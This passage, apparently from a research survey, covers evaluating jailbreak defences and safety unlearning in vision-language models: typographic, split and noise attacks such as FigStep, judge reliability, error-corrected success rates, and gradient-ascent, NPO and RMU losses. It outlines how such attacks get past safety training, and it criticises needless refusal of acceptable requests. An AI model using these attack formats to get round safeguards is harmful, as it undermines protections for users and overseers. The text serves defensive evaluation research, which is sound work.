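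A high success rate for undisguised requests can be a warning sign. On this set, the rate ranged from 31% to 52% across models and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. The models might be very unsafe, but many of the prompts might also be ordinary questions that a good assistant should answer.

The FigStep questions raise the same doubt. When Gong and colleagues typed them into MiniGPT4 with Llama 2, the ASR was 5% on the first seven topics and 67% on the last three, which concern expert advice. Those three topics account for about 85% of the successful attacks with typed questions. Gong and colleagues blame inadequate safety training. But a general medical question, for example, may have an acceptable answer, in which case teaching a model to refuse it makes the model less useful without making it safer.

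Before testing any model, an evaluator should have at least two people compare each request with a written policy and mark it as a clear violation, borderline or acceptable. For an image-text attack, they need to judge the image and text together. The main attack success rate (ASR) should use only the clear violations. Acceptable requests belong in the test for needless refusal. The evaluator should report ASR on borderline requests separately, because a fall in that rate could be good or bad.

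### Overlap between training and test data

An unlearned model may do well on a test because it was trained on the test items. Chakraborty and colleagues guarded against this by excluding the mini JailBreakV items from the training data they drew from JailBreakV-28K, but two other kinds of overlap could remain.

Training and test data can overlap in their underlying requests. JailBreakV-28K has 14 items per request on average, so removing a test item from the training data can leave the same request in that data with a different picture or disguise. Separate collections can also share requests. Luo and colleagues took some of the JailBreakV-28K requests from BeaverTails, and Chakraborty and colleagues cite the BeaverTails paper as their source for PKU-SafeRLHF, the forget set for textual unlearning. Some mini JailBreakV requests may therefore resemble text used in unlearning.

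Training and test attacks can also overlap in form. Chakraborty and colleagues used all of FigStep to train one of their models because the set was too small to divide, and they acknowledge that JailBreakV contains items similar to FigStep's. A model trained on FigStep has therefore already been trained on one of the attack formats in mini JailBreakV, even if the questions are new.

The safest way to split the data is by request, before turning any request into an attack, so that all versions of a request go to the same side. To catch paraphrases, an evaluator can convert the requests into vectors that represent their meaning and look for close pairs across the split. Luo and colleagues used this method to limit near-duplicates within their collection. Testing a familiar attack on new requests is still useful, but it is a narrower test than using an attack that was not part of the training.

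### Failure to read the image

Weng and colleagues warn that a low ASR does not necessarily mean strong safety training. In their study, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT4 seemed to resist FigStep well. But InstructBLIP merely repeated the words in the picture, and MiniGPT4 treated the prompt as a request to generate an image and replied that it could not.

Similar failures affect other tests. On VLGuard's unsafe queries, Chen and colleagues found that the original LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 64% of the time, irrelevant ones 30% of the time and refusals only 6% of the time, so most of its "safe" answers were irrelevant. Text-only tests can fail too. CogVLM had an ASR of only 8% on Gong and colleagues' typed questions, largely because it misunderstood them and often replied that the image contained no such information. Its ASR was 87% on the typographic versions.

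To control for this, an evaluation can pair each attack with a harmless counterpart in the same format. For a typographic attack, the counterpart might be a card with the same layout that asks how to repot a plant. The test should require the model to carry out the request, since InstructBLIP would have passed a test that only asked it to copy the words. For a noise attack, the counterpart could be a harmless typed question next to the altered picture.

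The evaluator should run this control before and after unlearning. Suppose a model's typographic ASR falls from 60% to 10%, while its success on harmless cards falls from 90% to 15%. If the model reads harmful and harmless cards equally well, then both before and after unlearning it gave harmful answers to two thirds of the harmful cards it could act on. The whole fall in ASR could then come from the model becoming worse at following instructions in images.

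### The same request in both forms

Typed requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and images from JailBreakV differ in topic as well as route. Topic alone can change the ASR considerably. Across the 16 policies in JailBreakV-28K, the ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B ranged from 1.7% to 64.2%. To compare the routes, an evaluator has to send the same requests through both.

Gong and colleagues did this with 50 questions and three VLMs. They also separated the effect of FigStep's wording from the effect of moving part of that wording into an image.

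| Form of the request | LLaVA-1.5-13B ASR (%) | MiniGPT4 (Llama 2) ASR (%) | CogVLM ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Full FigStep wording, all typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Full FigStep wording, request in the image | 92 | 90 | 82 |
| Original question in the image, with a typed request to answer it | 0 | 26 | 4 |

For LLaVA, the new wording accounts for 28 points of the 60-point rise and the image for the other 32. For MiniGPT4, most of the rise comes from the image. The last row shows the risk of making a typographic test by putting questions straight into pictures. On LLaVA, this gave an ASR of zero, which an evaluator who had not also run the stronger version could easily mistake for safety.

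A workable test set could start with about 300 reviewed requests that were not used in unlearning. Each request would appear in five forms: plain typed text, typed text with a blank image, a typed jailbreak, a typographic attack and a split attack. Every form would have a harmless counterpart. The blank image is included because *The Uncontrolled Variable* found that adding one can change how often a model refuses. If the evaluator has the computing power, noise attacks can use the same requests. The published sets then serve as a second test, which allows comparison with earlier papers.

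### MMJ-Bench

Weng and colleagues built MMJ-Bench because researchers had been testing attacks and defences with different data, models and measures. They tested every attack with the same 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a text benchmark. FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and Hades build images around the request, and Hades also adds noise. VisualAdv, ImgJP and AttackVLM rely on optimised noise. The researchers used GPT-4 and HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers, and MM-Vet, a general test, to measure utility.

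Weng and colleagues also tested four defences in MMJ-Bench. One was supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard, with 5,000 extra harmless examples. AdaShield adds a safety instruction to the input. JailGuard rotates the image and looks for inconsistent answers, while CIDER removes noise from the image and checks how much this changes the image's similarity to the text. Weng and colleagues list Chakraborty and colleagues' textual unlearning method among existing defences but did not test it, so MMJ-Bench cannot show how unlearning compares with these four.

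The defence results are less uniform than the attack results. Weng and colleagues tested AdaShield only on the three attacks that build images and CIDER only on noise attacks, and they fine-tuned four of the six models on VLGuard. Some of the rates for AdaShield and CIDER, such as 0.6%, cannot come from one answer to each of 200 requests, which would give multiples of 0.5%, so Weng and colleagues may have tested these two defences on fewer requests. The average scores for AdaShield and CIDER are not directly comparable with those for the other defences.

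The VLGuard results are still a useful standard for unlearning. By the HarmBench classifier, SFT on VLGuard cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR to zero on all the attacks, including those with optimised noise, and the model's MM-Vet score stayed at 0.31. On Qwen-VL, the same training only cut FigStep's ASR from 42% to 33%. Since ordinary fine-tuning can reach zero on LLaVA, an unlearning method that does the same has shown no advantage over it on these attacks. An evaluator looking for an advantage would also need to run both methods on a model like Qwen-VL.

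## Deciding whether a response is harmful

The choice of judge alone can change an attack success rate (ASR) by tens of percentage points, as Weng and colleagues' two rates for FigStep on LLaVA-1.5-7B show. An evaluator can check how reliable a judge is by having people label a sample of responses and comparing their labels with the judge's.

Three rates measure how well the judge's labels match human labels. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful responses that the judge marks as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmful. Precision is the share of the responses it marks as harmful that people also consider harmful. False positives raise the measured ASR, and missed harmful responses lower it.

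### Refusal phrases

Target-string ASR counts every response as a successful attack unless it contains a phrase from a list, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". This check takes almost no compute, less than any other judge, and always gives the same text the same verdict. Balaji and colleagues used 28 phrases, drawn from earlier jailbreak studies and their own models' outputs.

A phrase list can misclassify both harmless and harmful responses. "I don't know" is not on the list, so it counts as a successful attack even though it gives an attacker nothing. The list also includes single words such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful", so a model that gives full instructions and then warns that they are dangerous would count as having refused.

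These mistakes can account for most of the measured ASR even before unlearning. On FigStep's typographic images, the original IDEFICS-9B had a target-string ASR of 92.6%, but the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 marked only 0.3% of its responses as unsafe. Nearly all its responses were neither refusals nor, according to the classifier, harmful. A model that failed to act on the text in the images would produce this pattern.

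*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared several automatic judges with human scores for 1,361 responses to 17 text jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order to humans, with a correlation of −0.39. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past safety training often make the model less capable, so it stops refusing but gives vague or incoherent answers.

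### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard uses MLCommons's list of hazards, and version 4 accepts images as well as text. HarmBench's classifier instead takes a description of one harmful behaviour and checks whether the response is an example of it.

Unsafe content is not the same as a successful attack. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can be written in neutral language. In Souly and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's moderation tool, which screens for unsafe content, understated harmfulness by 0.16.

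*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four classifiers on 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed two of the 50 harmful responses (4%) and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful responses. Because the sample of harmful responses was small, the 95% interval for Llama Guard 3's miss rate is wide, from about 1% to 13%.

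They then had another language model rewrite the responses in different styles without changing their meaning. A human annotator, who did not see the original labels, agreed with them almost perfectly. Yet when the responses read like stories, the miss rate rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench classifier and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard, another classifier. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before but wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless responses. This is a problem for measuring unlearning because further training can change a model's writing style, and that change alone could lower the classifier ASR.

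Llama Guard's errors also vary from test to test. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), version 3 agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors were false positives. Llama Guard also marked many harmless answers as unsafe on the multi-turn jailbreaks of *MultiBreak* (2026). But Balaji and colleagues found that version 4's errors on unlearned VLMs were mostly harmful responses it missed. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a classifier's error rate from one paper holds for another model or attack.

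### Language models with a scoring rubric

A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge if it gets the request, the response and instructions for scoring. In StrongREJECT, the method that Souly and colleagues developed, the judge first decides whether the model refused. It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and the method converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is:

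score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If a response is not a refusal and its ratings are 4 and 3, the ratings become 0.75 and 0.5, and the response scores their average, 0.625. An incoherent response should get the lowest rating on both scales and score 0, the same as a refusal. To turn scores into an ASR, the evaluator has to choose a threshold for success.

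StrongREJECT had an average bias of 0.01, and its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. HarmBench's classifier also had an average bias of 0.01, with a correlation of 0.82.

Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses to text jailbreaks. Five of the six used the same underlying language model, so differences between those five came from their instructions and procedures. JADES, which splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, was the most accurate on both sets (92.3% and 95.2%). StrongREJECT came second (89.5% and 93.0%). Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. JADES's developers built one of the two sets, but JADES also led on the other.

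When most responses are harmless, a judge can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about many of the responses it marks as successes. On the second set, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but about 35% of the responses it marked as successes were failures according to the human labels. Its published rates imply about 30 false positives and 18 false negatives among 330 responses. These errors partly cancelled out, so its ASR would have been 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels. They might not cancel out on a model with a different mix of responses.

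*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found automatic judges much less reliable. The researchers attacked four open text models and used a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT to flag apparent successes. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a balanced subset, four other automatic judges were on average barely more accurate than guessing. Even when the judges all agreed, they were wrong about some kinds of request.

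This contradicts Mu's results less directly than it seems to. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only responses that one judge had already flagged, so it leaves out the plain refusals that most judges get right. It also can't show how many harmful responses the judges missed. One of its attacks sampled up to 10,000 responses per request. If all 10,000 were harmless, a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would still flag about 100 of them. When harmful responses are rare, a judge can therefore be right about 90% of ordinary responses and still be wrong about most of those it flags.

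For newer models, missed jailbreaks may be a larger problem than false alarms. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked an automatic judge against human labels for 600 jailbreak attempts, most of them on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses but missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a test set's mix of topics affects how far the measured ASR falls below the true rate.

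### People

Human labels are the standard for checking the other judges, but they are expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have five people score each of 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response. Their rubric judge could score 3,756 responses, from a dozen jailbreaks each tried on 313 requests, for less than a dollar.

The labels also depend on what the annotators have to decide. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. Souly and colleagues considered how useful a response would be to an attacker. Mu counted partial successes as successes. The same set of responses could therefore have several "true" attack success rates. The annotators in *AI Security Leaderboard* were experts in attacking models but not in subjects such as biology, and a non-expert may not be able to tell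 whether technical instructions would work.

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every response belongs in one category. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, two raters agreed on whether the text was coherent for 85.2% of responses, but kappa was only 0.24. Almost all the responses were coherent, so chance agreement under the kappa formula was about 80%.

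### Degenerate output

Balaji and colleagues give three examples of degenerate output from LLaVA-1.5-7B after unlearning. In one, the model wrote that it didn't know the answer and suggested looking online, then repeated the exchange seven times. In another, it repeated the user's question seven times. In a third, it wrote twelve times that it wasn't sure it understood. Target-string ASR counts all three responses as successful attacks because they contain no listed refusal phrase, even though none of them helps an attacker.

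Target-string matching can make effective unlearning look like a failure. After unlearning on image attacks, LLaVA had a target-string ASR of 40.3% on 72 typed requests but a classifier ASR of 13.9%. Balaji and colleagues attribute the gap to degenerate responses and unusual refusals.

Switching to a classifier fixes only part of the problem, because a classifier that correctly marks gibberish as safe can't distinguish a model that has learned to refuse from one that can no longer write a sentence. When Chen and colleagues applied gradient ascent to LLaVA, both the ASR and the refusal rate fell to zero. If none of those responses contained a refusal phrase, the target-string ASR would have been 100%, and a developer could not have told from either ASR that the model had broken down.

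Some classifiers also make mistakes on broken text. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge, used by Huang and colleagues, that marked responses as successful attacks when they contained only special tokens for unknown words or the end of a text, so Huang and colleagues had to filter these responses out. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test models with safety modifications, but it warns that judges may do even worse on defences that train a model to answer harmful requests with meaningless text.

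### The 2026 check on unlearned models

Balaji and colleagues checked both of their automatic judges against human labels, using responses from before and after unlearning. Three annotators each labelled 250 responses, including 175 that all three labelled. They did not know which model or test a response came from, whether it came from before or after unlearning, or how the automatic judges had scored it. They labelled a response "unsafe" if it provided harmful information, "safe" if it was a refusal or broken text, and "borderline" if it was a refusal that leaked some harmful information. They could also skip a response.

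On the shared responses, human-judged ASR fell from 60.3% before unlearning to 24.1% afterwards. These figures combine several models and tests, so neither is the ASR of a particular model. All three annotators chose the same label for 63% of the responses, and two of the three agreed on another 30%. The remaining 12 responses, for which each annotator chose a different label, were labelled borderline. The 36-point fall changed little whether these were counted as safe, counted as unsafe or left out.

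Balaji and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 for their three annotators' choice between safe and unsafe, which suggests good agreement. They also report only 0.54 or 0.55 for each pair of annotators, although a kappa for three annotators is normally close to the average for the pairs. The lower values may include the borderline and skip labels, but the gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 0.77.

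| Judge | Precision | Recall (TPR) | FPR | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target strings | 69% | 72% | About 16% | 79.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 90% | 51% | 2.9% | 81.4% |

Target-string matching and Llama Guard agreed with people about equally often but made different mistakes. String matching produced many more false positives, while Llama Guard missed about half of the unsafe responses. After unlearning, Llama Guard missed 74% of them.

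Balaji and colleagues offer two explanations for these misses. One is that the classifier doesn't detect subtle, partial compliance by unlearned models. The other is that it labels repetitive, degenerate refusals as safe. Only the first explanation fits their method. The annotators also had to label broken text as safe, so the classifier's labels would match theirs in those cases.

The rates in the table are consistent only if about a third of the labelled responses were unsafe, but about half of those labelled by more than one person were. Balaji and colleagues therefore probably used all 400 labelled responses, including 225 that only one person had seen. The 26% figure must also be based on far fewer unsafe responses than the overall recall. If there were 30, for example, its 95% interval would run from about 14% to 44%.

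### Correcting a measured rate

Let α be the true share of responses that are harmful. The judge marks a fraction TPR of these as harmful, which contributes TPR·α to the measured rate. The other responses, a share of 1 − α, are harmless, and the judge wrongly marks a fraction FPR of them. The expected ASR is therefore:

expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Collecting the terms with α gives FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α. Solving for α then gives the correction:

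α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the human-labelled sample.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the first formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe models appear different. Each model gives a harmful response half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured ASR is 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first model, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second, since 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 and 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which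 two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake on other models.

The same thing can happen in a comparison of one model before and after unlearning. Suppose the model gives harmful responses 40% of the time at both points, but the classifier's recall falls from 60% to 26% because the model now writes differently. If the FPR stays at 2.9%, the measured ASR would fall from about 26% to 12%, even though the model would be no safer.

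The 13.9% that Llama Guard gave the unlearned LLaVA shows how much the correction can matter. Using the overall recall of 51% and the FPR of 2.9%:

α = (0.139 − 0.029) ÷ (0.51 − 0.029) ≈ 0.23

With the recall of 26% that Balaji and colleagues found after unlearning:

α = (0.139 − 0.029) ÷ (0.26 − 0.029) ≈ 0.48

So the true rate might be 23% or 48%, depending on which recall figure applies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. Here that would give 12.5%. This lowers the estimate when it should raise it, because the correction removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed.

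Both corrected figures assume that error rates pooled across Balaji and colleagues' models and tests also hold for LLaVA on these 72 typed requests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this the judge-invariance assumption. The target-string result allows a rough check of it, since the corrected results from both judges should give the same α. Correcting the target-string ASR of 40.3% with that judge's pooled error rates gives about 43%, far from the 23% that the same method gives for Llama Guard, so at least one set of pooled rates probably doesn't fit this test. The 43% is closer to the 48%, but this may be a coincidence. If LLaVA produced an unusual amount of degenerate text, the target-string FPR would be higher than 16% here, and the true rate would be lower than 43%.

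The correction also magnifies sampling error. The 13.9% is 10 responses out of 72, and its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 24%. The corrected interval runs from 10% to 43% if recall is 51%, and from about 21% to 90% if recall is 26%. Uncertainty in the recall itself would widen both intervals. When TPR and FPR are close, the correction's denominator is small and the corrected rate is too unstable to use.

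A near-zero measured ASR can be lower than the assumed FPR, and the formula then gives a negative number. An ASR of 1% with an FPR of 2.9% might mean that the model is very safe, but it could also mean that the FPR came from a different kind of test.

The correction applies to one-shot ASR. False positives build up over repeated attempts. If a model gave only harmless responses and a judge with an FPR of 2.9% made independent errors, the best-of-20 ASR would still be about 44% (1 − 0.971^20). An evaluator who reports best-of-K results should have people check the flagged responses.

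### A procedure for judging an unlearned model

An evaluator can collect human labels for the model under test instead of relying on judge error rates measured elsewhere. Two automatic judges with different weaknesses, such as a phrase list and a safety classifier, can be used to choose which responses people should read. Suppose the evaluator has one response from the unlearned model to each of 300 harmful requests. The evaluator sorts the responses into four groups by the two judges' verdicts, then has people label every response in the small groups and a random sample from the large ones.

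| Judges that mark a success | Responses | Number labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Phrase list only | 90 | 45 | 9 | 18 |
| Classifier only | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 180 | 60 | 3 | 9 |

The estimated total is 49 harmful responses, or 16%. The phrase list alone would have given 37% and the classifier alone 10%. The evaluator needs 135 labels instead of 300. If the evaluator left out responses that neither judge flagged, the estimate would miss about 9 of the 49. The same labels show that the classifier's recall on this model is about 45% (22 of 49).

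The evaluator then needs people to label a separate sample of the original model's responses, since the judges' error rates may have changed. The annotators should use a written definition of harm and see responses from both models in one shuffled list, without model names or automatic verdicts. At least two people should label each response, with a third to settle disagreements. The confidence interval must account for the sampling within each group, because each harmful response found in the last group of the table counts as three.

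Annotators should record degenerate output separately from harm. A simple program can flag sentences that repeat several times, but people should check its results, since some incoherent text doesn't repeat. The evaluator should report the share of degenerate responses before and after unlearning. If the human-judged ASR falls from 50% to 5% while degenerate output rises from 1% to 60%, the model has mostly stopped producing usable text for these requests. Only tests on harmless requests can show whether it has stopped doing so for those too.

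## How unlearning changes the model

After unlearning, a model may refuse a harmful request, change the subject or produce gibberish. Which of these it does depends largely on the loss, the number that training minimises. One part of an unlearning loss penalises harmful answers, and another penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour. The developer sets the trade between safety and utility by choosing the balance between these parts, before anyone measures an attack success rate (ASR).

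### The three-term loss

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, proposed a three-term loss for text-only models. Chakraborty and colleagues adapted it to VLMs, and Balaji and colleagues reused that version. All three terms measure how likely the model finds certain text. For an input x and an answer y, the standard measure is the cross-entropy loss:

ℓ(x, y) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

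Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given the input and the preceding tokens. The loss is small when every token in the answer has a high probability.

- **The harm term** is ℓ(harmful request, harmful answer). Training raises it, which makes the harmful answer less likely. This is gradient ascent.
- **The refusal term** is ℓ(harmful request, "I cannot assist with this"). Training lowers it, which makes the refusal more likely.
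- **The utility term** is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and current models on harmless inputs. Training lowers it to keep the two models' outputs close.

For a single next token, the KL divergence is:

KL = Σᵥ p₀(v) × log(p₀(v) ÷ p(v))

The sum runs over every possible token v, where p₀ is the original model's probability and p is the current model's. It is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the original model gives "cat" a probability of 90%, and all other tokens are grouped as a single alternative. The divergence is about 0.0005 if "cat" falls to 89%, and about 0.37 if it falls to 50%.

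With the weights that Chakraborty and colleagues used, the total loss is:

L = −0.5 × harm + 1 × refusal + 1 × utility

Each training step then changes the language model's parameters σ by a small amount, set by the learning rate η:

σ_new = σ − η × (−0.5 × ∇harm + ∇refusal + ∇utility)

The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which a term rises fastest. The two minus signs in front of the harm term cancel, so the step goes up the harm term's gradient and down the gradients of the other two terms.

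Yao and colleagues' original middle term trained the model to answer harmful requests with random harmless text taken from unrelated questions. They assumed the developer had no examples of good replies, and accepted nonsense as a reply to a harmful request. Chakraborty and colleagues switched to a fixed refusal, partly because some evaluation tools check for one. This trains the model to produce the kind of phrase that target-string ASR counts as safe.

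### One token by hand

Suppose someone asks the café's assistant for the lemonade recipe. In choosing the first word of its answer, the model gives a score of 2 to "Squeeze", which would begin the recipe, 1 to "Sorry", which would begin a refusal, and 0 to "Purple", which would be nonsense. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so "Squeeze" gets 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 66.5%.

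For the harm term, the gradient for the harmful word's score is the word's probability minus 1, which is −0.335. The gradient for each other word's score is that word's probability. With a learning rate of 1 and a weight of 0.5, an ascent step changes the three scores by −0.167, +0.122 and +0.045. The refusal term works the same way, with "Sorry" as the target and the signs reversed.

| First word | Before | After ascent only | After refusal term only | After both |
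|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze | 66.5% | 60.3% | 36.2% | 30.0% |
| Sorry | 24.5% | 29.6% | 55.1% | 61.1% |
| Purple | 9.0% | 10.1% | 8.7% | 8.9% |

Ascent alone makes nonsense more likely as well as refusal, because it only specifies what the model should not write. The refusal term causes most of the change in the first word. Ascent may matter more later in the answer, because it lowers the probability of every token in the recipe, including those after "Squeeze". The refusal term covers only the words of the refusal, so it does not directly train the model for cases where an attack has already made it start the recipe.

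This example adjusts the scores directly, but real training adjusts parameters that the model uses for every input. *Confess What You Know* (2026) gives an approximation for the side effects of one ascent step:

increase in loss on other data ≈ η × (gradient on the forget set · gradient on the other data)

The dot is an inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. The model's answer to a harmless question about how long lemonade keeps would therefore probably degrade more than its answer to one about train times. The utility term doesn't prevent this at the first step, because the current and original models are still identical and the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero. It starts to counteract the damage only once the model's answers to harmless inputs have begun to change.

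### What the three weights control

| Term (weight) | If the weight is too low | If the weight is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (0.5) | Harmful answers remain likely, especially once begun | Gibberish, even on harmless inputs |
| Refusal (1) | The model has no substitute for the harmful answer | Needless refusals |
| Utility (1) | Ordinary answers get worse | The model barely changes, and harmful answers survive |

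Protecting ordinary behaviour more strongly can also improve forgetting, up to a point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) made a text model forget facts about invented authors while varying the weight of a similar protective term from 0 to 5. Utility rose throughout, but forgetting improved only up to a weight of 2 and then got worse. They suggest that the protective term preserved the model's sentence patterns while the forgetting term removed the facts.

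The weights 0.5, 1 and 1 do not suit every model. Yao and colleagues used them to unlearn harmful answers in OPT-1.3B, a small text model, but raised the harm weight to 2 for OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B. Chakraborty and colleagues say the weights need tuning. Balaji and colleagues applied the three values from that study to three VLMs with different designs, so differences between those VLMs' results could partly reflect how well the weights suited each one.

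The same loss weights can also have different effects depending on the code. If the code sums the loss over tokens, a harmful answer of 200 tokens contributes far more terms than a six-token refusal, but if it averages over tokens, the two answers count equally. Multiplying all three weights by the same number changes almost nothing under AdamW, the optimiser that Balaji and colleagues used, because AdamW rescales the gradients.

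In Yao and colleagues' results, it is hard to attribute an effect to one term. On OPT-1.3B, gradient ascent with the utility term cut the rate of harmful replies to new harmful prompts from 53% to 3%, but the replies were mostly repetition. With the random-answer term added, the rate was 7% and the text was much more varied. On Llama 2 7B, the text was varied without the random-answer term and repetitive with it. But the OPT run with random answers used a tenth of the learning rate, and the Llama 2 run with random answers used a harm weight of 2 instead of 0.05. Each difference could explain the change in that model's text.

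### Why gradient ascent can wreck a model

The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes gradient ascent and descent methods as the most widely used approach to unlearning in language models. Their main danger is that the loss they try to raise on harmful text has no upper limit. Cutting a token's probability from 100% to 1% raises that loss by 4.6, and cutting it from 1% to 0.01% raises it by another 4.6. The second cut makes little practical difference to safety, but it improves the training objective just as much.

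The push also gets stronger as the harmful answer becomes less likely. In the café example, the gradient on the score for "Squeeze" had a size of 0.335 when the word's probability was 66.5%, and it approaches 1 as the probability approaches zero. In ordinary training, by contrast, gradients shrink as the model learns its examples. Ascent therefore pushes hard even against harmful answers that the model would never have given. *Confess What You Know* studies a similar problem, in which a forget set includes facts the model never learned. Developers can reduce this problem by building the forget set from the model's own harmful replies, as *SafeEraser* did.

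When Yao and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, the loss on harmful answers was above 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful prompts with blank space or nonsense, but it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. A high loss on the forget set is poor evidence of safety because the loss measures only the recorded answers, and a model can phrase a harmful answer in other ways.

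Zhang and colleagues call this breakdown catastrophic collapse. They prove that, in a simple classification model, ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point at a steady rate, no matter how much the model has already forgotten. Gradient clipping, which Balaji and colleagues used, caps the size of each step but doesn't give ascent a stopping point.

### Negative preference optimization

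Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade as the model forgets. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by dropping the preferred ones. The loss is the average over the forget set of:

(2 ÷ β) × log(1 + r^β), where r = p(y | x) ÷ p₀(y | x)

The ratio r compares the current probability of the harmful answer with its original probability, and β is a positive setting. As r approaches zero, so does the loss, which cannot fall any further. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with making NPO more stable. The gradient is the same as for ascent, multiplied by a weight:

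W = 2r^β ÷ (r^β + 1)

At the start r is 1, so W is 1 and NPO takes the same step as ascent. Suppose the answer then becomes a hundred times less likely. With β = 0.6, the value *Safety Mirage* uses for LLaVA, W falls to about 0.12. With β = 0.9, the value in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), it falls to about 0.03. If β is close to zero, W stays near 1 and NPO behaves like plain ascent.

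Because r refers to the whole answer, it falls a hundredfold when the probability of each token in a 100-token answer falls by only 4.5% (0.955^100 is about 0.01). The push can therefore weaken while each token of the harmful answer is still quite likely. A high β protects the model sooner but risks leaving more of the harmful behaviour in place.

In Zhang and colleagues' proof, the parameters' distance from their starting values grows only logarithmically with the number of NPO steps. In their experiments on Llama 2 7B, only NPO with a protective term passed their test of forgetting 10% of the invented authors while keeping most of the model's utility. The test compared each model with one retrained without those authors. Safety unlearning has no such comparison model, so the result supports NPO's stability more directly than its safety.

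### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations instead of the probabilities of its answers. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) describes the usual version, which picks a layer and a fixed random vector u. It then trains the model with:

L = ‖M(harmful) − c × u‖² + α × ‖M(harmless) − M₀(harmless)‖²

M is the current model's activation at that layer, M₀ is the original model's, c sets how far training pushes the activations for harmful inputs, and α is the weight for utility. The squared double bars denote squared distance. Training moves the activations for harmful inputs towards a meaningless target and keeps those for harmless inputs where they were. Later layers then receive little usable information when the input is harmful. The target is a fixed point, so the distance can shrink to zero, whereas plain gradient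 ascent can keep raising the loss without limit.

The method grew out of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of hazardous knowledge in text models. An early version, CUT, used a more meaningful direction, the difference between the activations for "You are a novice" and "You are an expert" in a hazardous subject. On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. An implementation of Yao and colleagues' method left biosecurity accuracy at 59.5% and cut MMLU to 45.2%. CUT's developers ran this comparison, so they may have tuned the other method less carefully. Unlike ASR, multiple-choice accuracy measures what a model knows rather than what it will help with.

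### NPO and RMU in a VLM

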